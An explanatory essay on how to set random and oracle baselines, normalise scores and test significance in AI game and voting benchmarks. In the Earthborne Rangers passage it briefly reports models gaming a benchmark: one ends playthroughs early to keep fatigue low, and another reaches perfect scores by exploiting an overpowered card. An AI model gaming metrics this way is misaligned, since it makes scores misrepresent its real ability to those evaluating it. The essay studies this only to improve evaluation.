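Plurality shows how much the random baseline depends on the list of actions. With five candidates there are 120 rankings but only five distinct votes, because the rule ignores everything below the top name. A random ranking differs from the honest one 99.2% of the time, but its top name differs only 80% of the time. The other 19.2 percentage points come from harmless reorderings of the lower places. A model that chose its top name blindly could therefore have a false-manipulation rate of 80% and look somewhat better than random voting when compared with the published floor.

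The same duplication doesn't affect the success rates. Each candidate heads 24 of the 120 rankings, so every candidate has the same chance whether we pick a ranking or a name at random. Equivalent actions change the random baseline's success rate only if some choices have more duplicates than others. Suppose a card player holds an ace and four interchangeable worthless cards. Picking a card at random gives the ace one time in five, while picking at random between "ace" and "worthless card" gives it half the time.

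Such uneven duplicates occur in practice. ProcGen is a set of video games with computer-generated levels, in which programs choose among 15 action codes. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, found that each of eight games has only 4 to 11 actions with different effects. In the game Miner, three codes all move the player left, so a player who picks codes at random goes left 20% of the time. A success floor should use the same list of actions the model has to choose from, since the duplicates are part of the task. For charges such as false manipulation, the evaluator should first merge actions with identical effects.

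Approval voting raises a related difficulty. The benchmark defines the honest ballot as the top half of the voter's ranking, rounded up, or three of five candidates. But a voter who approves only the top one or two hasn't misstated any preference, because no approved candidate ranks below one who is left out. Six of the 32 possible ballots are honest in this wider sense, counting those that approve nobody or everybody. Accepting all six lowers the random false-manipulation rate for five candidates from 96.9% to 81.3%. Across the three sizes, the rate falls from 92.7% to 66.7%.

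Approving one name rather than three can elect a different winner, so a wider definition would also change which elections count as manipulable. The published prompts make the narrow definition hard to defend. One of the four asks for a ballot according to the voter's true preferences, but neither that prompt nor the explanation of approval voting mentions the threshold, so complying requires a guess about how many names to approve.

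### Play that runs over many steps

Suppose a task has ten steps with four options each, one of them correct. A random player gets 25% of the steps right on average. It gets all ten right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{10} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

If each step has $b$ options and only one is correct, the random baseline is $1/b$ for the share of correct steps and $(1/b)^T$ for $T$ correct choices in a row. A model that is right 80% of the time at each step completes all ten steps of a task about 11% of the time. With four options per step, that is below the 25% random baseline for the share of correct steps, but more than 100,000 times the chance of completing the task at random.

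The power formula assumes that one sequence is correct and that any mistake is fatal. Most games are more forgiving. Take a piece that has to travel three squares to the end of a corridor. At each step a random player moves it forward or back with equal probability, and a step back from the start leaves it where it is. The exact chance of arriving comes from keeping a probability for every square and moving half of it each way at every step:

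| After step | Start | Square 1 | Square 2 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 3 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 5 | 31.25% | 28.1% | 12.5% | 28.1% |

With a limit of three steps, the random baseline is $(1/2)^3$, as the formula predicts. Allowing two extra steps more than doubles it. The baseline therefore depends on the benchmark's step limit, and anyone who extends the limit has to recompute the baseline.

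*AstroMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for spacecraft agents, uses this kind of calculation, along with full enumeration, for its random baseline. Its random player picks among the valid options one step at a time, without access to the history, but never picks the option that ends the task. Excluding that option can raise the baseline a great deal. If each of ten steps offered four ordinary options and one that ended the task, a player who picked randomly among all five would complete all ten steps only 11% of the time. The higher baseline is also more useful for testing whether a model chooses well among the ordinary options.

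When a game has too many states for such a table, the random baseline has to be estimated by playing the game at random. *CogArena* (2026), which puts models through psychology experiments, ran ten sessions per task with a script that presses random valid keys, and scored them with the same code as the models. In an earlier run, random key presses had passed some criteria too easily, including one in a set of repeated games. The developers tightened or replaced most of these criteria and dropped one. They now report that random play passes each criterion in less than half of its sessions. This standard is lenient, since a criterion that random play passes 40% of the time would still meet it.

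Ten sessions of random play give only a rough estimate of the baseline. If the true chance of passing is $p$, the standard error after $n$ independent runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For $p = 0.2$, that is about 13 percentage points after ten runs and 1.3 after a thousand. Random play requires no model calls, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at ten. If success is very rare, even a thousand runs may contain none, and the true chance could still be as high as about 0.3%. The exact calculation is worth doing in such cases.

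Keshari recommends running the random player on the same levels and with the same software as the model, which took minutes in ProcGen. A random baseline from one task can't safely be reused for another. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026) ran a random player for 300 steps in several text games. It averaged −289 in a small crafting game, −80 on a frozen lake full of holes, and 0 in three household tasks. One of their planning methods scored 0.8 in the crafting game, and another scored 1.0 in a household task. These raw scores are nearly equal, but the first is almost 290 points above random play and the second is one point above it.

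### Random play in Earthborne Rangers

Earthborne Rangers is a board game, played almost entirely with cards, in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The research organisation Epoch AI has models play its opening section repeatedly to see whether they learn from experience. Damage, called fatigue, removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who takes less fatigue has more rounds to pursue objectives.

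Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) gives these figures from July 2026:

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |

Epoch AI places the models closer to random play than to the expert, but how much closer depends on the column. In fatigue, the models have covered 1.4 of the 2.9 points between random play and the expert, or 48%. In rounds per day, they have covered 2.4 of 9.7, or 25%. The two columns fit a deck of 24 cards that loses one card per round in addition to fatigue, which gives $24/(3.5+1) = 5.3$ rounds for random play. Because fatigue is in the denominator, each point saved adds more rounds than the one before. The 25% figure is probably the better guide, because rounds are closer to what a player wants.

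Neither column is the game's score. Gemini 3.1 Pro had very low fatigue in a few playthroughs because it ended them as fast as it could, in ways that cause no fatigue. The expert's figures come from one experienced player's recollections and are a human reference rather than an oracle.

Newer models have made the July comparison out of date. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page reports that since the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, frontier models have on average played better than the median human and occasionally as well as the best. A summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* researcher page adds that Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it let players bypass fatigue and travel. There are no fatigue figures for the newer models, so we don't know where they fall between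 random play and the expert on that measure.

The ban changes the list of valid actions, which affects both the random baseline and the best achievable score. It probably has little effect on the baseline, since random play would rarely use the card to full effect, and a much larger effect on the best achievable score. A change in scoring affects the baseline more. The headline score used to be the average of a model's last playthroughs and is now the better of the last two, which also raises the score of random play. If a random playthrough achieved either no objectives or two, with equal probability, its average would be 1, while the better of two playthroughs would average 1.5. The benchmark's charts have human reference lines for the score out of 21 but no random one. For a fair comparison, a random line would also need to use the better of two playthroughs.

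### Floors that are harder to beat than random play

Random play is a weak baseline in many tasks, and a simple fixed rule may be harder to beat. Which baseline is harder can depend on the measure. In the voting benchmark's 300 manipulable elections, the rule "always vote honestly" never succeeds, so random voting is harder to beat. In the other 300, honest voting is always optimal, so over all 600 elections the rule submits an optimal ballot exactly half the time without considering anyone else's vote. A model that chose an optimal ballot in 55% of all the elections would beat the honest rule by only five percentage points.

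A do-nothing agent is a better baseline than a random one when inaction is safe and many instances call for no action, as in the airline tasks of τ-bench, where the do-nothing agent passed 38%. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) explains why random play is not a substitute for doing nothing. An agent that presses random keys in Minecraft changes almost nothing, so it does only slightly worse than an agent that does nothing. In an environment where random actions break things, the same agent may do terribly, and a model can beat it just by being careful. Deb and Krishnan's textbook ordering rule, which ignores all the symptoms, solves this problem for the inventory task.

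To show that a model responds to the situation, the natural floor is the best that a player can do without seeing it:

$$r_{\text{blind}} = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i(a).$$

If every instance offers the same actions, the best constant action never scores below the random baseline, because it earns at least as much as the average action. For the coin that favours heads, it scores 0.7 instead of 0.5. Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, the best constant action is paper. Always playing paper also earns the oracle's payoff, so the headroom is zero. A perfect score in such a test doesn't show that the model used any information about the instance, so a benchmark needs instances with different best actions.

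In a game with many steps, the blind player can be a program trained with the screen blanked out. ProcGen uses such a program to set the zero point of its scale, where 1 is the top. Keshari found that the trained programs played Dodgeball clearly better than a random player but scored −0.02 on this scale, so they had learned no more than a player could learn without seeing the game.

A greedy rule takes the option that looks best immediately and ignores the consequences. It is the baseline to use before crediting a model with planning or with reasoning about other players. For plurality voting, an obvious greedy rule is "vote for whichever of the two front-runners you prefer". In the three-voter election, the front-runners are a and b and the voter prefers b, so the rule finds the optimal ballot without trying the alternatives. It won't always work, since three or four candidates can be tied,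 but running it on the 60 manipulable plurality elections would take a few lines of code. Models have probably read this advice many times, so until someone runs that test, a high score under plurality would be weak evidence of strategic calculation.

The choice of instances can fix the greedy rule's score in advance. *AgenticPosesRanker* compares its model with a conventional program that picks the candidate with the best calculated score. The study chose five cases in which this program succeeds and five in which it fails, so the program's 50% doesn't estimate how well it does on ordinary cases. The random baseline for the same ten cases is 7.7%, so a model that scored 40% on them would do about five times as well as chance but still worse than the program.

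## Placing a score between the references and testing it against chance

The oracle and the floor together define a scale. If a model scores $m$ on instances where the floor scores $r$ and the oracle scores $u^{*}$, its *normalised score* is

$$z = \frac{m - r}{u^{*} - r}.$$

The score $z$ is the model's lead over the floor divided by the headroom, which is the oracle's lead over the floor. The floor therefore gets 0, the oracle gets 1, and $1 - z$ is the optimality gap as a share of the headroom. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, leaves $z$ unchanged, so it doesn't matter whether a game pays in cents or euros.

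### Two voting rules and a reversed order

Suppose a model finds a profitable ballot in 40% of the manipulable Borda elections and 50% of the manipulable instant-runoff elections in the voting benchmark. (The model is invented.)

| Rule | Model | Random ballots | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 40% | 12.81% | 0.2719 / 0.8719 = 0.31 |
| Instant runoff | 50% | 29.93% | 0.2007 / 0.7007 = 0.29 |

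The model's normalised score is slightly higher under Borda than under instant runoff. Its raw score is ten points higher under instant runoff, but that whole lead is due to random ballots succeeding more than twice as often under that rule.

Statisticians have long used the same formula to measure agreement between two raters, such as two doctors reading the same X-rays. In *Cohen's kappa*,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

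$p_o$ is how often the raters agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree if each gave their usual mix of answers without looking at the case. If one rater is the model, the other is the oracle, and every instance has one right action, then $p_o$ is the model's success rate and 1 is the oracle's success rate.

The difference is in the baseline. Suppose a task has two actions, and action A is correct in 80% of instances. A model picks A 90% of the time and is correct 82% of the time.

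| Floor | Its success rate | Model's normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks either action at random | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Keeps the model's own mix of answers, without looking (kappa) | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Always picks A | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Most of the model's lead over random picks comes from preferring A, and very little from telling the instances apart. Kappa corrects for part of that preference, but its floor depends on how often the model picks A. Another model that was right 82% of the time but picked A only 80% of the time would have a kappa of 0.44. A floor shared by all models is safer for ranking them.

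Equal steps on the normalised scale also need not be equal steps in skill. *Cross-Entropy Games for Language Models* (Hongler and Emil, 2025) points out that raising a win rate from 0.95 to 0.999 can be a much greater improvement than raising it from 0.5 to 0.55, although the gain in score is about the same. The first improvement is worth about 690 Elo points and the second about 35. The paper proposes using a base model's performance as the unit instead. That could make the steps more even, but the score would no longer show how far a model is from the best possible play.

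### Each measure needs its own floor

In the voting benchmark, random ballots reach 22% of the oracle's discovery rate but only 4% of its mean rank gain (0.050 places out of 1.260). Suppose a model discovers a profitable ballot in 40% of all manipulable elections and gains 0.40 places on average. Its normalised scores are

$$\frac{0.40 - 0.2201}{1 - 0.2201} = 0.23 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.40 - 0.050}{1.260 - 0.050} = 0.29.$$

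Someone who carelessly applied the 22% floor to the rank gain would get 0.12 instead of 0.29.

The two measures also differ in what lowers them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest that a model with a high discovery rate and a mean gain far below the oracle's finds helpful ballots but misses the best ones. Missing the best ballots can explain only a small part of such a gap. A successful ballot gains at least one place, and the oracle averages 1.26, so at least 74% of the manipulable elections offer exactly one place, and every profitable ballot in them is optimal. A model that succeeded in every election would average at least 1.0, even if it always made the smallest possible improvement. If a model discovers 90% of the opportunities, its successes alone add at least 0.9 to its average. An average of 0.8 would therefore show that some of its failed ballots elected worse candidates than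 honest voting would have.

### Averaging over instances with unequal headroom

Suppose a benchmark has two instances with headrooms of 1 and 10, and a model beats the floor by 1 on the first and by 2 on the second. Its normalised scores are 1.0 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.6. But it gained 3 of the 11 available points, which is 0.27. Writing $g_i$ for the model's gain over the floor on instance $i$ and $h_i$ for the headroom, the two averages are

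$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{h_i} = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sum_i h_i} = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,(g_i/h_i)}{\sum_i h_i} = 0.27.$$

The mean of ratios weights every instance equally, while the ratio of totals weights each instance by its headroom, so an instance with ten times the headroom counts ten times as much. If the payoffs are all in one currency, as in the inventory task, the ratio of totals shows how much of the available money the model captured. Payoffs from different games can't be meaningfully added because they have no common unit. A sensible compromise is to take the ratio of totals within each game and then average across games. Researchers should choose a method before they see the results, because the mean of ratios and the ratio of totals can rank models differently.

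Most problems with the mean of ratios come from instances with tiny headroom. If the floor earns 100, the oracle earns 100.1 and the model earns 99, the normalised score is −10, and one such instance can cancel ten perfect ones. The headroom may also be smaller than the error in the simulations used to estimate it, and then the ratio means very little.

One remedy is to remove such instances before any model runs. Deb and Krishnan drew their fifty STOCKTAKE seeds from a pool of 200 and discarded candidates on which the floor and the oracle cost nearly the same. They chose the seeds based only on the hidden events, so no model's result could influence the choice. The drawback is that the average then describes only difficult episodes. They also deliberately overrepresented pile-ups of three or more problems, so STOCKTAKE's mean skill doesn't estimate performance in an ordinary half-year.

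Instances with zero headroom have no normalised score, but they can still show whether a model holds back when it has nothing to gain, as the non-manipulable elections do. Negative headroom, as on STOCKTAKE's excluded seed, means that the floor scored higher than the supposed upper reference. More simulation may correct this. If it doesn't, the oracle needs the floor's policy as one of its options, because a player who can choose that policy should not do worse than the floor on average. Until someone fixes the oracle, only the raw difference between model and floor is safe to report for that instance.

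Some benchmarks clip low scores. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) divides profit by the revenue from selling to every customer with no stock left over, and replaces negative results with zero. The paper does this because ratios as extreme as −100 would otherwise dominate the average over its 1,320 instances. But a method that earns 0.8 on half the instances and loses money on the other half gets the same 0.4 as one that earns 0.4 every time. If zero is defined as the average score of random play, clipping also raises random play's mean above zero. For example, if random play is equally likely to score 0.5 above or 0.5 below its average, clipping raises its mean from 0 to 0.25.

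*IDA-Bench* (2025), a test of data analysis, keeps the negative scores and also gives the share of runs that score above −0.05, which shows how often an agent nearly matches or beats the baseline. This seems the better choice. However, its average covers only runs with a valid submission, so an agent that submits nothing on the hardest tasks may avoid low scores there.

### What happened with Atari scores

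The best-known warning about normalisation comes from video games. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) ran learning programs on 55 Atari 2600 games and looked for a way to combine scores on very different scales. One method they tried divides the program's score by the absolute value of a random player's average score. This method uses the random player's average as the unit of measurement but does not subtract it from the program's score.

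In Freeway, the random player scores almost nothing, so dividing by its score turned the learning programs' scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program got a ratio above 1. The ratio also depends on a game's starting score. In Boxing, random play averages −1 and one program averages 44, so dividing by the absolute value of the random score gives 44/1 = 44. If every score were 100 points higher, the same play would give 144/99, or about 1.5.

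Bellemare and colleagues also tried a scale on which the worst of 37 simple policies, such as pressing one button throughout, scores 0 and the best scores 1. This fixes the zero point, but the gap between the worst and best policies can still be tiny. In Zaxxon, the best simple policy scored 2 points and a learning program called LSH scored 3,365, well over a thousand times the gap. Because of that one game, LSH looked far better when scores were averaged over all games. Yet in game-by-game tests, another program, BASS, was significantly better than LSH in 36 games and significantly worse in 17. The median over games, which Bellemare and colleagues also report, is much less sensitive to such outliers. They also plot the share of games in which a program reaches each normalised score, which shows whether a good average comes from many games or a few.

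*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) still uses the formula with both references, applying it to simulated robots. In a reaching task, random play scores −5,024 and the "optimal" score is 12,000, so a raw score of 0 becomes 5,024/17,024, or about 0.30. In a task where a robot dog has to walk, random play scores 0, so a raw score of 0 stays 0. The "optimal" values come from earlier studies, and many are round numbers such as 700, 800 or 12,000. This suggests that they are agreed targets rather than computed optima, so a score of 1 wouldn't necessarily mean perfect play.

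Averaging scores across games is also still a problem. In *ANO*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a training method of that name on 40 Atari games, with random play at 0 and a human player at 1. The mean was 3.86, the median 0.81, and the mean of the middle half of the scores 0.94. Changing one setting raised the mean to 5.53 but lowered the median to 0.61. A few games in which programs score many times the human result can produce a mean this high. Using an exact oracle as the upper reference prevents this, because no player can average more than 1, but it does not limit how far scores can fall below the random baseline.

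### Could random play have produced this score?

A normalised score above 0 may be luck, particularly on a small set of instances. To find out how likely random play is to score at least that high, we need the distribution of its scores on the same instances.

Each instance has its own chance of success $r_i$ under random play, so the number of successes is a sum of coin flips with different biases. For example, if a random ballot is optimal with probability 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 in three plurality elections, the chance of no success is $\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{5} = 40\%$. The chance of exactly one success is 43.3%, of exactly two 15%, and of all three 1.7%. Random play would therefore do at least as well as a model with two successes one time in six.

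For longer lists, a program adds one instance at a time. If $P(k)$ is the chance of $k$ successes so far, then after instance $i$

$$P_{\text{new}}(k) = (1 - r_i)\,P(k) + r_i\,P(k-1).$$

This calculation is quick for 300 elections and gives exact probabilities. For measures such as mean rank gain, it is easier to simulate a random player voting in all the elections several thousand times and count how often its average equals or exceeds the model's.

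The standard error of the success rate under random play is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i r_i(1-r_i)} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\bar r\,(1-\bar r)}{N}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the $r_i$. The right-hand side treats all the instances as equally easy. Differences between them can only reduce the error, usually by little. For optimal ballots in the 60 manipulable plurality elections, the exact value is 5.63 percentage points and the bound is 5.67.

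The voting benchmark has 300 manipulable elections, 60 for each rule and 20 for each combination of rule and number of candidates. The table below applies the bound with a floor of 22%. Its third column shows the lowest score that random play would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Elections | Standard error, at most | Score needed to beat chance | True success rate that passes four times in five |
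|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.4 points | 26% (79 successes) | 28% |
| 60 | 5.3 points | 33% (20 successes) | 38% |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 45% (9 successes) | 52% |

The full set can therefore reliably detect a model whose true success rate is about 6 points above the floor. The elections for one rule need an advantage of about 16 points, and a single cell of 20 needs about 30. A model that succeeds in 8 of 20 elections has nearly twice the expected success rate, but random play does at least as well 5.4% of the time. (These figures use the average floor. For individual rules, the standard error on 60 elections ranges from 4.3 points under Borda to 5.9 under instant runoff.)

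The invented model from the beginning of this section scores well above chance. Its 24 successes in 60 Borda elections are about six standard errors above the floor, and its 30 under instant runoff are more than three. The reversal in its normalised scores is much less certain. Dividing by the headroom magnifies the sampling error to about 0.07 for the Borda score and 0.09 for the instant-runoff score, and the two scores differ by only 0.03, with a standard error of about 0.12. The model's higher raw score under instant runoff is therefore not evidence that it plays better there, but the data wouldn't show that it plays better under Borda either.

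Researchers can detect smaller differences by adding instances or by removing luck from each result, as the poker benchmark does.

### When models and prompts share elections

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to use four models and four prompts, which would give 4,800 responses in the manipulable elections, but from only 300 different elections. If an election is easy, several models will probably solve it under several prompts, so the 16 responses to each election aren't independent. Treating all 4,800 as independent would reduce the standard error from 2.4 points to 0.6. If the correlation between responses to the same election were 0.5, the 4,800 responses would give about as much information as 565 independent ones.

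Their plan handles this correctly, with a *bootstrap* that resamples whole elections:

1. Within each cell of 20, the program draws 20 elections with replacement, so some appear twice and others not at all.
2. It takes all 16 responses to each drawn election along.
3. It recalculates every score and difference of interest.
4. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

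For normalised scores, the third step should also recalculate the floor and the oracle from the drawn elections. The resulting interval estimates how the score would vary with a new set of similar elections, whereas the chance test compares the score with random play on the existing ones. The bootstrap can break down in small cells. If a model fails in all 20 elections, every resample contains only failures and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though a model with a true success rate of 14% would fail all 20 about 5% of the time.

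Comparisons between models are more precise when the models face the same elections. Suppose one model succeeds in 120 of the 300 elections and another in 104. If they had faced different elections, the gap of 5.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.9, could easily be luck. But if they faced the same elections, the first model alone might have succeeded in 30 and the second alone in 14. If the models were equally good, those 44 elections would split like coin flips, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time.

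Two models tested on the same elections have the same random floor, so it cancels when their scores are compared, but it doesn't cancel when the elections differ. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues registered a hypothesis that models discover more manipulations under plurality than under instant runoff. They state it in raw rates, but random ballots do three points better under instant runoff. If the raw rates were equal, the models would therefore be using slightly more of the headroom above the floor under plurality.

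Repeating a run on the same election measures how consistent the model is, but it doesn't replace testing on more elections. If a model always succeeds in 40% of elections and always fails in the rest, a second run adds no information. Repetition can also make blind play look skilful. Suppose a model always ranks the candidates alphabetically, and the names carry no information. On average it succeeds about as often as a random ballot, but with some luck it succeeds in 8 of 20 elections. After 15 runs it has 120 successes in 300 responses, which looks like 7.5 standard errors above the floor. The 15 answers to each election are identical, so the evidence is still only 8 successes in 20 elections. Averaging the runs for each election, then counting each election once, prevents this error.

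### Sixteen chances to be lucky

Four models under four prompts give 16 scores to test against chance. If all 16 came from independent random players and each test had a 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false success would be $1 - 0.95^{16}$, or 56%. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which leaves 0.31% for each. It keeps the overall chance of a false success at or below 5% even when the scores are correlated, as they are here.

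| Elections | Score needed, one test | Score needed, 16 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 29% |
| 60 | 33% | 38% |
| 20 | 45% | 55% |

On the full set, the correction makes a difference of only three points. Holm's method refines the correction by applying the 0.31% threshold only to the most extreme result, then 5%/15 to the next, and so on until a result fails its threshold. It gives the same guarantee and never yields fewer successes.

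The number of tests should include every score the researchers looked at, which is 240 here (16 in each of 15 cells). Random players with a 22% chance of success would reach 45% in four or five of those cells, so reporting only the best cells could make chance results look like a discovery. Researchers can also reduce the number of tests beforehand. Only two of the four prompts tell the model to get the best winner it can, while the others encourage honest voting, so a test of strategic ability could reasonably be limited to the eight scores in each cell from those two prompts.

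### Better than chance without reading the ballots

Passing the chance test shows that a model's choices aren't random, which is much weaker than showing strategic ability. With 300 elections, 79 successes are enough to pass, although they amount to only 6% of the headroom. With 30,000 elections, a success rate of 22.5% would pass. The normalised score and its confidence interval are therefore more informative than a pass.

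Even a very high score can come from following a simple rule. Suppose a voter in a three-candidate plurality election prefers x to y and y to z. If an honest vote elects x, the voter has nothing to gain by voting differently. If it doesn't, no other ballot can elect x either, because x would have one vote fewer. The only possible improvement is to elect y instead of z. In every manipulable election of this kind, the right ballot therefore has the voter's second choice on top.

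A model that always puts its second choice first would get all 20 of these elections right without reading anyone else's ballot. Random play would do that about once in 3.5 billion attempts. But the model would also vote dishonestly in all 20 elections of the same kind where no dishonest ballot helps, sometimes electing its second choice when its favourite would have won. Detecting this habit requires scores from both halves of the benchmark. A paired test against this rule would also be much harder to pass than a test against random ballots.

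Another check needs no further model calls. Researchers can translate each ballot into positions in the voter's own ranking, such as "second choice, then first, then third", and score it in a different manipulable election with the same rule and number of candidates. If a model has used the other voters' ballots, its success rate should fall when its ballots are scored in different elections. The model that always puts its second choice first would still succeed 20 times out of 20.

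## Reading scores near or below the random baseline

A model that scores no better than random play may be unable to play the game, or it may have sent answers that the software couldn't read, misread the board, followed a policy that the benchmark doesn't reward, or understood the goal backwards. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to know, besides the score, how many answers were invalid, what kinds of mistakes the model made, and what happens when they change the prompt.

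### Losing at chess without being checkmated

In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 language models each play 30 games against an opponent that makes random legal moves. On each turn, the model can request the board or a list of legal moves, or make a move. It forfeits the game after three invalid replies, or if ten exchanges pass without a move. A game that reaches 100 moves per side is a draw.

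The results differ sharply between reasoning models, which work through a problem in a separate text before they answer, and the others:

| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model won by checkmate | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Model lost by checkmate | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model forfeited through invalid output | 24.4% | 71.9% |

Kolasani and colleagues count a draw as half a win, which gives the non-reasoning models an average score of 13%. A random player in the model's seat would score close to 50%, with a small disadvantage from moving second. The non-reasoning models score far below this baseline almost entirely because of forfeits. In the 28.1% of games they finished, they scored $13.0/28.1 = 46\%$, about the same as random play. The reasoning models' score rises from 60.5% to 80% if we leave out the forfeits.

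The overall score can be misleading. DeepSeek-R1 scored 32% and Qwen2.5-Max scored 48%, but DeepSeek-R1 was the better chess player. It forfeited 18 games but won seven and drew five of the other twelve. Qwen2.5-Max never forfeited, but it drew 29 games and lost one, so it never beat an opponent that moves at random.

Forfeits also become more likely as games get longer. If a model has a 1% chance of forfeiting on each move, it completes 74% of 30-move games but only 37% of 100-move games. A model that can't checkmate its opponent therefore has more chances to forfeit. About 62% of the mistakes had little to do with chess, because they were replies that the software could not interpret as any action. The other 38% were illegal moves.

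Kolasani and colleagues tested whether better formatting would raise the weak scores. They let DeepSeek-R1 propose replies alongside two copies of GPT-4.1 mini, and a GPT-4.1 model wrote the final reply. This combination finished every game and scored 63%, about twice as much as DeepSeek-R1 alone. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 42% to 79%. Most of the improvement seems to come from recovering reasoning models' good moves that had been lost to bad formatting, rather than from combining proposals, since groups made up only of non-reasoning models finished their games but won none.

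The averages leave out another 35 models that scored 0%. They all forfeited every game, so their scores don't measure how well they play chess.

These results describe models from 2025 and earlier. The project's README, *LLM Chess*, reports that reasoning models such as o1, o3 and o4-mini saturated the random-opponent test during 2025, so the project added a chess engine as a stronger opponent. The *LLM Chess Leaderboard* now ranks models mainly by Elo rating. It also plots their win rate without technical losses against the share of the maximum game length they complete, which distinguishes weak play from communication failures.

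An Elo rating can still mix weak play with forfeits. Kolasani and colleagues put the random player at −122, which predicts a score of 10.5% against the engine's weakest setting. OpenAI's o3-mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, scored 10.6% against that engine. But in its 30 games against the random player, it never lost by checkmate, won 10% and forfeited 37%. Its play looks somewhat better than random, with frequent forfeits. Timeouts count as losses against the engine, so they may have lowered its score further.

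### How to score an unreadable answer

Suppose a model gives invalid output on 30% of instances and succeeds on half of the rest, while random play succeeds 22% of the time. Its score depends on how the benchmark treats the invalid answers:

| Treatment of invalid output | Score | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | $0.7 \times 0.50 = 0.35$ | 0.17 |
| A random valid action replaces it | $0.7 \times 0.50 + 0.3 \times 0.22 = 0.416$ | 0.25 |
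| The evaluator leaves it out | 0.50 | 0.36 |

In general, if a share $e$ of the output is invalid, the model scores $m$ on the rest, and the substitute scores $d$, the observed score is

$$m_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)\,m + e\,d.$$

Counting invalid output as a failure sets $d$ to 0. This is reasonable if the question is whether the model can do the whole job, because a customer can't use an unreadable answer. But it can put a model's score below the floor even when its valid choices are better than random. With 30% invalid output and a success rate of 0.30 on the rest, the model scores 0.21, just under the floor of 0.22.

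Replacing invalid output with a random valid action sets $d$ to the floor $r$. The normalised score is then $1-e$ times what it would be without invalid output. Apart from luck, the model can fall below the floor only if its valid choices are worse than random ones. The replacement makes the score easier to interpret, but it credits the model with the random actions' successes. The formula applies to tasks with one decision. In a long game, one random move can turn a winning position into a losing one, so replacing 1% of the moves can lower the score by much more than 1%.

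Excluding invalid answers inflates the score of a model that gives them mostly on hard instances. With perfect formatting, its success rate could be anywhere from 0.35, if it failed all the instances it had answered invalidly, to 0.65, if it succeeded on all of them.

Some benchmarks substitute a fixed default action. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) does this for a board game in which up to seven players negotiate and then give simultaneous orders to their armies. If a model sends an invalid order or doesn't respond in time, the software tries again, then orders the unit to hold its position. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders. Holding is safe in some positions and wasteful in others, so the effect of this default varies. The default can also make a model look cautious when it has only made formatting errors, unless the log separates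 chosen holds from substituted ones.

The voting benchmark assigns an invalid ballot the outcome that an honest ballot would have produced. A model that answered every prompt with gibberish would therefore have a discovery rate of 0%, a false-manipulation rate of 0% and an average gain of zero, the same as a voter who is always honest. Only its invalid rate of 100% would distinguish the two. Benchmarks should publish the invalid rate next to the main score, however they score invalid answers.

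### Scores that depend on the harness

A *harness* is the software that presents the task to the model, reads its answers and carries out its actions. *LMGAME-BENCH* (2025) tests 13 models on six video games, including Tetris, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Super Mario Bros. In the basic version, models that can process images receive screenshots. The benchmark can also add a text description of the screen, a record of recent moves, and notes about earlier failures.

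The share of runs that beat random play rises from 60% without these supports to 86.7% with them. Random play uses neither vision nor memory, so the supports don't change the random baseline, and the improvement has to come from the models. Statistical tests confirmed higher scores in five of the games, but not in Super Mario Bros. However, the 60% figure excludes text-only models, and *LMGAME-BENCH* doesn't state whether the 86.7% figure does too, so the two may not cover exactly the same models.

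Both percentages are also less impressive than they sound. A random player would beat its own average in about half of its runs if its scores were spread evenly around that average, so 60% is not far from chance. Some of the successes among the 86.7% are probably luck too.

Models such as o4-mini did much better at Sokoban when they were given the positions of the boxes and walls in text. Their low scores without this help accurately measured how well they played from screenshots, but not how well they planned. Such help can also add skill that the tested model may lack. In Super Mario Bros. and the courtroom game Ace Attorney, OpenAI's o3 describes the screen for every model, so a weaker model's score partly reflects what o3 noticed.

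The interface can matter even when the game is presented as text. In *LLM Chess*, o4-mini on its low reasoning setting scored 73% when it had to request the board and the legal moves, and 97% when the prompt contained both and it only had to choose a move. The same change raised Grok 3 Mini's score from 62% to 72%.

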